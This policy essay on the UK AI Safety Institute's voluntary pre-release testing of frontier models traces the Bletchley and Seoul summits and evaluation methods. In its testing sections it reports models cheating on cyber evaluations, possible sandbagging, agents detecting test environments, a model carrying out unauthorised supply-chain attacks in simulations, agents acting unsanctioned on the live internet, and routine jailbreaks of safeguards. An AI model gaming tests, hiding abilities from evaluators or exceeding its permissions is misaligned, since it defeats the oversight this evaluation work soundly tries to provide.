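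The timetable appeared only after release, when it could no longer reveal OpenAI's launch plans. AISI could publish the same kinds of dates for its own tests at little commercial cost, so that Parliament could see how much time the institute gets. The 60 parliamentarians who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro had asked Google for similar information.

### Did access without a law work?

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to more than two years of tests. Companies gave AISI unreleased models, some with safeguards removed, and Anthropic trusted the institute with a model that the company considered too dangerous for the public. Even the dispute with the White House ended less than three weeks after it became public. Events have also supported Donelan's argument that new models would arrive faster than a law, because AISI was testing unreleased models while Parliament had passed no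 law on them.

The known cases of pre-release access are skewed towards successes. Nearly all of them involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies that had agreed to cooperate before Bletchley. Companies can also publicise successful tests, while refusals usually stay private, so nobody outside the government can work out how often AISI asked for a model and didn't get it.

Critics can reply that a promise of access matters most when someone would rather not keep it. By that test, the arrangement did badly. AISI did not get the version of Anthropic's new model best suited to testing its hacking skills, which the company considered the strongest of any model it had released. Officials then had to wait for the US government to change its mind.

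However, giving AISI access in September would have been inconvenient mainly for the US government. Anthropic had given AISI the first Mythos, apparently held back Mythos 5.1 at the US government's request, and said it wanted to widen access quickly. The episode is therefore weak evidence that companies drop their pledges when testing becomes expensive, but much stronger evidence that a company's pledge is worth little to a foreign government if the company's home government objects.

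As far as the reports show, the White House's request was not binding, so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably have refused it. But three months earlier the same administration had cut off Anthropic's foreign users. A company that expected another ban, or hoped to sell to American agencies, had good reason to comply.

AISI's dependence on cooperation varies by developer. It would need Mistral's consent to test an unreleased model, and the French government could also object. It could expect little help from Zhipu or the Chinese government. AISI can test Zhipu's open-weight models without permission as soon as they are released, but that is too late for the pre-release testing ministers wanted at Bletchley.

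A British law requiring companies to have a model tested before selling it in Britain would have helped only partly in September. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to American organisations at launch. It could have covered Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, but Anthropic would then have had to defy the White House, delay the British release or break British law.

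A binding agreement with the US would address the problem more directly. It could guarantee AISI a fixed number of days with each American model, perhaps after the US had finished its own tests, and allow exceptions only for stated security reasons. The April 2024 memorandum contains no such guarantee, and the US had little reason to offer one while it could decide when Britain got access to each model.

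## What a government test before release can achieve

A test improves safety only if someone acts on the result. Officials can use the result to prepare for a danger, the developer can use it to fix faults, and the public can learn from it what the model can do. A government could also use it to decide whether the developer may release the model, but neither summit provided for that.

### Four uses of a test

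| Use | Who acts on the result | What the summit texts provide |
|---|---|---|
| Informing governments | Officials, who prepare or consider stepping in | Governments plan to share results with one another (Bletchley) |
| Helping the developer | The company, which fixes faults | Companies should consider outside results, as appropriate (Seoul) |
| Informing the public | Users, researchers and Parliament | Public trust is a shared aim (Bletchley); companies report publicly, with exceptions (Seoul) |
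| Deciding on release | An official, who permits, delays or forbids it | Nothing; the company decides |

Even the third use has little support. According to the UK government, the Bletchley participants wanted to support public trust through more testing, but they did not commit to publishing any results.

Britain ruled out the fourth use when it founded AISI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. The government wanted an early warning system, and it gave two reasons for testing models itself. Outsiders could not verify the results of companies' own tests, and some tests need secret knowledge that only governments have. For example, officials who know which step in making a weapon usually defeats amateurs can check whether a model helps with that step.

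UK AISI later gave a scientific reason for not certifying models. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) called the science "too nascent" for confident assurances that a system is safe.

### How AISI runs a test

AISI cannot test every model. It picks those most likely to have dangerous abilities, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide, and considers how widely people will be able to use them. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists four areas to examine:

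- misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological weapons;
- effects on individuals and society;
- the ability to act autonomously, for example by copying itself or deceiving people;
- how well the model's safeguards resist attack.

An early study of AI's effects on society tested a model's career advice. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were described as affluent, but only 13% of the time when they were described as less affluent. AISI has since dropped bias as a focus.

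Within each area, the testers work out how a model could contribute to real harm and design tasks around the steps involved. An attacker may need to find a flaw in a network, exploit it and then move between computers. AISI found that a model's skill can vary greatly between such steps, so a poor score on one is weak evidence about the others. If the danger comes from inexperienced attackers, the testers should write their prompts the way a beginner would.

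Automated tests come first because they are quick. The model answers sets of questions, and a second model marks the answers using a guide written by experts. The experts also mark answers themselves to check the second model's marking. In longer tasks, the model works as an agent and often has to find a hidden piece of text, or "flag". These tests are broad but don't resemble ordinary use, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

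Experts then spend time using the model. They may ask for help with the specific steps of a crime, or give it a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. This shows more about how a model works in practice, but AISI usually tries each scenario only once.

The most demanding method compares people working with the model to people working without it. Those without it can use internet search, since a model adds little danger if it only repeats what a search engine finds. In research before Bletchley, AISI found that models and search engines often gave users about the same information, though models could sometimes coach a user through a problem. The models were also wrong often enough that they might have made some novices less capable.

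To fit this work into the time before a launch, AISI devised three levels of testing:

| Level | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored attempts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert testing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing and sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

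A worrying result at one level triggers the next. In 2024 AISI described this approach as a pilot and an ideal it was working towards. The first level is the weak point, because if its quick tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody orders the slower tests that might find it.

AISI gives its findings to the developer but does not guarantee their accuracy, and the developer decides what to do. AISI publishes only some of its results and keeps details of its methods confidential.

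### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

The joint British and American test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now mainly of historical interest, but the institutes published unusually full details. They compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The main figures come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
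|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

An apprentice here means someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. In both hacking tests, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The models differed by only one task out of 14 in the British test and one out of 40 in the American test. No model solved an American challenge that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 75 minutes.

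British testers also helped the model during tasks to see how much help it needed. In one task, it had to redirect users of a network to a false address. It found every device on the network and made a correct plan, but could not carry the plan out even with an expert's guidance (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). An automated score would have shown only that the model failed.

In biology, the model scored well below human experts on most kinds of question without extra tools. It beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences once the American testers gave it specialist software. AISI kept its own biology results secret.

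The safeguards did worst. Both institutes tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, and the British testers could do so routinely.

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model. They did not report whether the company changed anything in response, and they cautioned against treating the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. Two governments and the developer therefore had the results before the launch, but the public got them only afterwards.

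### Mythos Preview in 2026

According to UK AISI, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time by late 2025. Testers needed harder tasks, so AISI built simulated networks on which a model has to carry out an entire attack.

One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos, became the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

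These figures come from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which also explains why they may overstate the danger. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

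The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers before it reached the machinery, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The result was also soon out of date. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

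AISI also had to revise its estimate of how quickly models' cyber capabilities were doubling, from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public when AISI published its results, and AISI did not say whether its tests had influenced the decision. The clearest effects of the tests were AISI's advice to organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs, and its plans for new simulations with active defenders. Following this advice would also make a company safer from other models.

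Some sceptics thought the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, these sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. Their argument is a fair warning against predicting disaster from a test score. But a few weeks without a catastrophe after a launch are weak evidence of safety, since a serious attack can take time to prepare and victims may not notice it at once.

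### Whether a result has changed a release

There is good evidence that developers fix faults that governments find. OpenAI reports that CAISI, the American institute, attacked its systems by combining ordinary software flaws with a trick for taking over an AI agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. The fix made the product safer, but such a quick repair would hardly affect a launch date.

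Evidence that a government's findings delayed a launch is much harder to find. The best-documented delay of 2026 followed a company's own tests. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing, and slowed work on it until stronger safeguards were ready. The US government did not order the delay. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

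OpenAI later said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it improved protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. It then judged the remaining risk low enough and released GPT-6 Astra in September. This is roughly what companies promised in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI made every decision itself.

On 28 September, more than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra's launch, UK AISI reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that the model had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks involve slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. AISI had also tested the model's behaviour for the launch, but the public learned of this result only when the model was already in use.

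No one can tell from the public record how often a government test has changed a release. Ministers refuse to discuss individual tests, and a company that postponed a launch because of AISI would have little reason to announce it. A tester can also influence a launch without delaying it, for example by persuading a company to tighten a filter or sell to fewer customers at first. Still, supporters of voluntary testing would have a stronger case if they could name a model a company held back because of what a government found.

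### What a test can miss

In 2024 the British and American institutes warned that users would probably find better ways to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to get around its safeguards, than testers had found in their limited time. The institutes planned to keep testing after release. This helps with models that companies can still update or withdraw, but much less with models whose weights have been published. Testers could also start earlier, but they would then examine a less finished model. For SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied an early version first and nearly final ones later, which seems a sensible compromise.

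More time would not fully solve the problem of elicitation, because a model can fail at a task it is able to do. It may have poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing power. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in each attempt at a simulated attack. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens could have got further than AISI did.

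Testers can partly address this. They can train a model further on the relevant tasks, give it better software or remove its safeguards. They can also run older models through the same tests, which shows whether a new one is more dangerous even if all the scores are too low. Successes are also much more informative than failures. For example, Mythos Preview's takeover of a whole simulated network showed that it was capable of this.

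A model's success on a test can also mislead. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the flag through a mistake in the test may lack the hacking skill the task was meant to measure. Testers can catch this by reading the record of what the model did, but they may not have time to do so before a launch.

Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. A model could hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules that it would break elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

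AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. It also makes some tests look like ordinary coding work, and several leading models did little better than chance when asked to tell those tests from real use. That is encouraging for coding tests, but testers cannot easily disguise a simulated attack on a power station. The models may also get better at spotting tests.

Testing carries its own risks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents taking unsanctioned actions on the live internet during AISI's tests in July 2026.

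### Testing the model or its use

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, thinks testing of this kind is too narrow. Its researchers interviewed dozens of specialists in AI and in fields such as medicine. On 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, they argued in *Safety first?* that tests of a model cannot establish whether the products built on it are safe.

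A developer can cheat by training a model on the test questions or choosing the tests that suit it. AISI's secrecy is a reasonable defence against this. In its 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AISI wrote 32 of the 47 hacking tasks itself and kept them private. The model did slightly worse on the private tasks, which could mean it had seen some of the public ones in training, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

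The researchers also worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which a government tests one version of a model and the company releases another. Small changes to a product can weaken its safeguards, so this can happen without intent to deceive. Developers could reduce the problem by giving testers the final version and telling them about later changes. AISI has proposed new tests after major updates, such as when a company connects a model to new software.

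The institute's most fundamental objection is that safety depends on how people use a system. A regulator assessing a drug knows roughly who will take it, in what dose and for which illness, but a general-purpose model might help both a pupil with homework and a hospital with its records. Testing the model alone shows little about whether either product is safe. The institute wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and test AI products where people use them.

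This criticism is convincing for many everyday harms. If a chatbot gives patients bad advice, the damage depends on who relies on it and whether a doctor checks it. The criticism is less convincing for the severe risks that the summits emphasised, because a model that can break into a network on its own is dangerous in many settings. The two kinds of test measure different things, and a government could fund both. AISI has accepted part of the criticism. In May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute, its chair wrote that many risks would come from a model's use "in a given context", and AISI started a programme to make society more resilient.

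After problems with one of its systems in 2026, OpenAI called tests before deployment "essential" but said that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss", according to IT Brief UK. The company had first limited the system to internal use, paused when problems appeared, and improved its safeguards before widening access again. Gradual release can reveal faults that two weeks of testing would miss, but it exposes some people to the system before anyone knows how it will behave.

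The Ada Lovelace Institute also called for AISI and other regulators to have legal powers to demand models and training data, and to block releases that appear too unsafe. It compared voluntary testing to a system in which drug companies set the standards for their own drugs and regulators cannot refuse approval. In a later report, covered in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, said policymakers should be wary of basing decisions on these tests alone.

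The two positions are compatible, because testers need less evidence to block a model than to certify it. A single serious fault would be enough to delay a release, and testers often find one, but certification would require showing that a model has no serious dangers, which current methods cannot do. The power to block a model would also need a clear standard. Testers could routinely get past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the institutes noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other systems. A regulator that treated any successful jailbreak as grounds for refusal might have had to block almost every leading model.

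## Why the summits settled on testing

The Bletchley summit produced none of the stronger measures that people urged on governments in 2023. One was a legal power to block dangerous models. Scientists and campaigners wanted a pause in development, agreed red lines or an international agency. Opposition politicians and the head of OpenAI wanted licences.

### The alternatives in 2023

The best-known proposal was a six-month moratorium on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for this pause in a March 2023 open letter, and asked governments to impose it if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

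British ministers avoided the letter's central request. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, the minister Paul Scully mentioned doubts about whether some signatures were genuine and noted that the letter was not aimed specifically at the UK. He said the government's plans, which included a team to monitor future risks, were "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter, although the letter mainly called for a pause. The government was also asked whether it would seek a six-month pause through the UN Security Council. In its answer, also on Parallel Parliament, it favoured working with international partners but did not mention a pause.

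Even so, the government soon hired one of the letter's signatories, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that he had written that spring that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". In June he took charge of the taskforce that became AISI, where his job was to test the models the letter had asked companies to stop building.

A pause also came up at Bletchley, where Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired a discussion on losing control of AI. The summary published in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) says that restrictions on some frontier development might be suitable in the near term, or "potentially even a pause". It adds that this would depend on governments being able to stop bad actors from getting around the restrictions. The testing statement issued the next day did not adopt the suggestion.

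Licensing had support inside the industry and the Labour Party. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. In June Lucy Powell, Labour's shadow culture secretary, said developers should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. She suggested an arm's-length body like those for medicines and nuclear power, according to The Spectator's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023). The UK government had already said in a March white paper that specific rules for large general-purpose models would be "premature". Licensing was on the agenda for one of the Bletchley roundtables, but the roundtable's published conclusions don't mention it.

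Labour wanted binding rules of some kind, the EU was already negotiating its AI Act, and the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a narrow AI bill. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the committee after the summit that ministers had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, pointed out that recent and current legislation was giving new powers to the communications and competition regulators. He thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if no other regulators needed any.

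Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, defended the government's position. He argued that in most fields AI increases the scale of familiar problems, so regulators need more skills and staff but not new powers. He made an exception for general-purpose AI, where he thought AISI could make a "unique contribution". The government therefore relied on AISI in the one area where Clifford accepted that existing regulators might not be enough, but it gave the institute no powers either.

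In October 2023 a group of scientists convened by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, called for red lines that AI systems must never cross and that would trigger a system's immediate shutdown. The Bletchley texts contain no such red lines. The nearest equivalents are the thresholds that companies set for themselves after Seoul.

The most ambitious idea was an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders suggested one in May 2023, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea in June. That month Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". In October he instead proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research but cannot inspect anyone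 (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Clifford told MPs that one concern about relying on a UN body was that such processes "traditionally take a long time".

The summit's organisers had never aimed for most of these options, so the summit did not really choose between them. Quartz reported that binding regulation was not among its goals, and a week beforehand Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that it would not deliver a new international regulatory framework. Clifford said his team would probably have been satisfied in the summer just to put AI safety on the international agenda. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* notes that concrete announcements were not guaranteed. The testing plan was near the top of what the organisers had hoped for.

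### Where the idea of testing came from

In May 2023, 21 researchers published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a detailed case for testing models for severe risks. They proposed two kinds of evaluation. One tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone build a weapon. The other tests whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down.

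The researchers suggested, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued harmful aims of its own. The developer of such a model could not dismiss a worrying result by saying that most customers are honest, and would need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that the model would behave as intended.

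Shevlane and colleagues also argued that governments should examine the model itself, because a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a use that seemed harmless. Many proposed rules, including the draft EU law, instead sorted AI systems by use, so that software for hiring staff faced stricter rules than software for recommending films. Their argument challenged British policy, which had favoured regulating the use of AI rather than the underlying technology.

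Before OpenAI and Anthropic widely released GPT-4 and Claude, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources. The summit's organisers could therefore propose a kind of testing that at least two companies had already accepted from a private group.

Several of the researchers later worked on the summit's plans. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to AISI, Paul Christiano became head of safety at its American counterpart, and Bengio led the summit's scientific report. This overlap makes it likely, though not certain, that the research influenced the plans.

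Thirteen of the 21 worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so a critic might suspect that the companies had designed their own supervision. But the researchers asked for much more than the companies accepted at Bletchley:

| Recommendation by Shevlane and colleagues | Result at Bletchley |
|---|---|
| Developers give outside researchers and auditors access | Companies recognised the importance of working with governments on tests |
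| Governments invest in safety testing | Governments planned to |
| Industry standards or law could set a minimum time for tests before release | Not included |
| Governments make outside audits compulsory for highly capable models | Not included |
| Regulation makes clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks | Not included |
| In a mature system, a risky training run could need approval from an auditor or regulator | Not included |

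The governments adopted the researchers' proposals for investment and cooperation but did not make testing compulsory. The researchers had also warned of "overtrust", where a good test result gives a company false confidence and could lead it to release a dangerous model. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. Their work supports testing within a system of rules much more than testing without one.

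### What participants said and what others inferred

The people who arranged the testing plan gave several reasons for it. Researchers and critics have suggested others that ministers or companies would be less likely to give in public.

| Possible reason | Basis |
|---|---|
| Governments needed knowledge before they could write rules | Stated by Sunak, Donelan and Clifford |
| Testing needed no new law | Ministers stated that laws were slow; that testing protected an existing policy is an inference |
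| Britain had expertise but little market power | Ministers stressed the expertise; the weakness is an inference |
| Companies kept the decision to release | An inference from the texts |
| Allies could treat testing as a matter of national security | Stated by Clifford |

### Governments needed to know more

Sunak asked in his October speech how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Only the developers were testing their models for safety, he said, and even they did not always know what a model could become capable of. Clifford also wrote, in The House's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, that private companies had dominated AI more than any other strategically important technology of the last 200 years, and that governments had lacked the skills and infrastructure to judge what AI could do.

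Sunak also treated testing as a first step towards regulation. At the end of the summit he said that governments should base any binding requirements on "empirical evidence that we'll get from our testing", according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

There was much truth in this. GPT-4 had surprised many experts, and participants in several Bletchley roundtables agreed that they were only beginning to understand such models. A law passed in 2023 with exact limits on what models may do could have become outdated quickly. The hacking tests that AISI considered hard enough that year became too easy for models within two or three years.

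In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the claim that nobody understood AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research on how the technology works and on its social and ethical risks. He was right about harms such as discrimination, which researchers had studied in detail, but his objection was less convincing for the severe risks at the centre of the summit, since few tests for them existed.

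A better objection is that ignorance justifies avoiding detailed limits, but not making access voluntary. If ministers needed evidence, a short law requiring companies to hand over models for testing would have helped them get it. Governments don't need to understand a new drug before they require its maker to prove it is safe. Scientists at one Bletchley roundtable said the "burden of proof on safety" should stay with the companies selling AI. The Conservative MP Damian Collins had made much the same argument in Parliament that spring.

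### Testing needed no new law

Ministers often said legislation was too slow. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, argued that the Online Safety Bill could not be the model for AI, according to PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*. Officials began work on that bill when David Cameron was prime minister, and it became law only the week before the summit. Donelan said an AI law would take about a year, while AISI could begin testing at once.

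But the government's reluctance to regulate predated the argument about speed. Since at least 2018, British governments had preferred to regulate uses of AI through existing regulators. After Brexit, ministers presented a lighter approach than the EU's as an economic advantage. Sunak called his refusal to "rush to regulate" a "point of principle", saying his government would always have a presumption in favour of innovation. Testing seems to have appealed to ministers because it let them respond to alarming risks without giving up this policy. This is an inference, but it fits what they said before and after the summit.

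Testing also suited a government that wanted to encourage start-ups. Clifford argued that safety checks should happen "at the model layer", meaning when a large company builds the underlying model. A small firm could then build a product on that model without proving that the model was safe. He criticised the EU's draft law and President Biden's order for trying to anticipate every possible problem, down to the level of a two-person company. This is a strong argument for focusing on a few large developers, but it equally supports a law that covers only those developers.

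Business reaction was mixed. The CBI (2023), which represents employers, welcomed the promise not to rush into regulation but asked for effective rules on immediate problems. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that firms across the sector wanted more clarity and oversight.

AISI could have started testing with voluntary access while Parliament worked on a bill. Matt Rodda, for Labour, complained that the King's Speech included a law on pedicabs in London but not one on frontier AI, as Parallel Parliament records. Parliament can also legislate quickly when ministers want it to, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week. Speed explains why the government began with testing, but its wish to avoid regulation better explains why it did not prepare a law at the same time.

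### Britain had experts but a small market

A country can influence AI companies if they are based there, need its customers or value something else it has. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that Britain lacked the US's direct influence over the industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. It did have Google DeepMind's headquarters, strong universities and an intelligence agency with relevant expertise. A testing institute used these strengths without requiring Britain to win a confrontation with an American company.

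Clifford gave a more flattering account in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. He said Sunak believed there was limited time to act and that Britain was "small and nimble enough" to do what other AI powers could not. Clifford was surprised by how few other governments had begun to build expertise. He also thought having DeepMind in London had made a big difference, because politicians could talk to Demis Hassabis and his team.

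Money and recruitment supported this strategy. Mian told MPs that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. Its advisory board included Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jack Clark of Anthropic later said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that the British one moved as quickly as a start-up.

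Besides expertise, running tests takes a lot of computing power. Rodda pointed out that earlier in 2023 the government had less computing power than Finland or Italy. Donelan replied that the government was spending £300 million on new research facilities in Cambridge and Bristol, the first of which would open that year.

Britain's weakness explains what the UK offered better than it explains what everyone agreed to. The US, which had the companies, experts and market, also left government testing voluntary, although Biden's order made some reporting compulsory. The EU had the market and was already writing a law, so the Bletchley plan supplemented its regulation. Small countries such as Singapore could gain from shared tests that they could not afford to develop alone. The governments supported testing for different reasons, which may be why the text committed them to so little.

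### Companies kept the decision to release

Under the Bletchley statement, a company could hear a government's worries about a model and release it anyway, which must have made the plan easier to accept. A licensing requirement would have let officials refuse permission, and a moratorium would have stopped the work. Testing also offered companies free expert advice and some reassurance for their customers.

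The companies had influence over the summit from the start. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak that May, they argued that Britain could lead an international summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. For the second day, the government invited the seven companies that had made promises to the White House that July, along with Mistral and Elon Musk's company, but no comparable group of critics took part that day.

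Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described the danger of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he reported a common suspicion that the largest companies wanted regulation because new rivals would find it harder to afford. He thought the government had done "reasonably well" at securing the companies' cooperation, which it needed, without entrenching them.

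Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture. He told MPs that companies building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and that the plan put the burden on a few very large corporations. His answer counts against the suspicion Martin described, since voluntary tests of the most advanced models create hardly any barrier for a new company, though a costly licence might.

The opposite suspicion, that the companies wanted to avoid being told what to do, is harder to dismiss. Altman had publicly asked for licensing, so OpenAI at least claimed to want more regulation than it got. But a company can ask for licensing in general terms and still oppose the details of any actual bill. If the companies accepted testing because it left them in charge, they had no reason to announce it. The evidence for this explanation is therefore mainly what the agreements allowed them to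 do.

Testing also had a drawback for the companies, because it delayed their products. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but Clifford thought it would feel much more pressure to hurry the next time because it now had competitors. Giving a government even a few weeks to test a model was therefore a meaningful concession.

Some observers noticed at once that nobody had decided what would follow a bad test result. PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* quotes Greg Clark as saying that the government would have to act if it found something dangerous, "but the mechanism for acting has not been determined". In the same article, Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that effective governance needed legislation, and Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, worried that the industry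 might treat the agreement as "job done". Even the roundtable Donelan chaired concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate".

### Allies could treat testing as national security

The summit's organisers wanted China at Bletchley but not in the meeting on testing. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always planned a session for "like-minded" countries on the second day, and that China had not refused to join it. China took part in a parallel meeting of ministers, which discussed the scientific report.

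Clifford gave two reasons. One was trust, since the tests were "quite intrusive" and the countries involved had long cooperated on security. Britain was very unlikely to share the secret knowledge behind some of the tests with China. The other was commercial. He said Chinese and Western AI companies were "in two separate universes", because the Chinese companies did not serve customers abroad and the Western ones did not serve customers in China.

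He later told ChinaTalk that the summit had two layers. The global one was "thin" and consisted mostly of dialogue, while cooperation within the West was "quite thick and getting thicker". Testing belonged to the Western layer. Allies could start it without China, whose participation a moratorium or a worldwide agency would have needed.

The commercial reason was weak even in 2023. Alibaba had published the weights of one of its models that August, so people outside China could already download it. Clifford also told MPs that China's controls on AI companies were stricter than anything in the West, though he attributed this partly to censorship. Those controls did not help British officials find out whether a Chinese model could assist a hacker in Britain.

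The security framing also had a drawback, because tests for weapons and cyberattacks do little about discrimination, fraud or job losses. One Bletchley roundtable called the social risks of existing AI an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". On the second day, some ministers warned about deepfakes in the coming year's elections, according to the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Labour's Kevin Brennan complained in the Commons that the government had left the creative industries out of the summit, and Donelan answered that it had consulted them beforehand.

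Martin feared that too much attention to unlikely AI disasters could repeat an earlier mistake. He wrote that governments had once warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and put effort into preparing for a catastrophe that hardly materialised, while ordinary software flaws allowed theft and disruption on a large scale. AI models can now carry out whole simulated cyberattacks, so the comparison is less reassuring about hacking than it was in 2023, but his point about dividing limited effort still applies.

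Clifford and Mian denied that the summit had neglected present harms. AISI's demonstrations there included biased career advice, and Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. Stilgoe, who had feared that the organisers would exclude civil society, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of people and issues. The criticism therefore applies more to the testing plan than to the summit as a whole.

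National security explains which countries joined the plan better than why the plan was voluntary, because the ten allied countries could have negotiated a testing treaty more easily without China.

### How the explanations held up

At Seoul, the main responsibility moved from governments to companies. The companies kept control of almost every important decision and again made no written promise to give governments access. This is the best evidence that company control mattered in the choice of testing.

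The Seoul summit also fits the security explanation. Zhipu, a Chinese company, could join because it could publish a framework without showing its models to a foreign intelligence service. Once companies from outside the West were included, the shared text covered what each company would do itself, while testing of unreleased models stayed with the institutes of a few allied governments.

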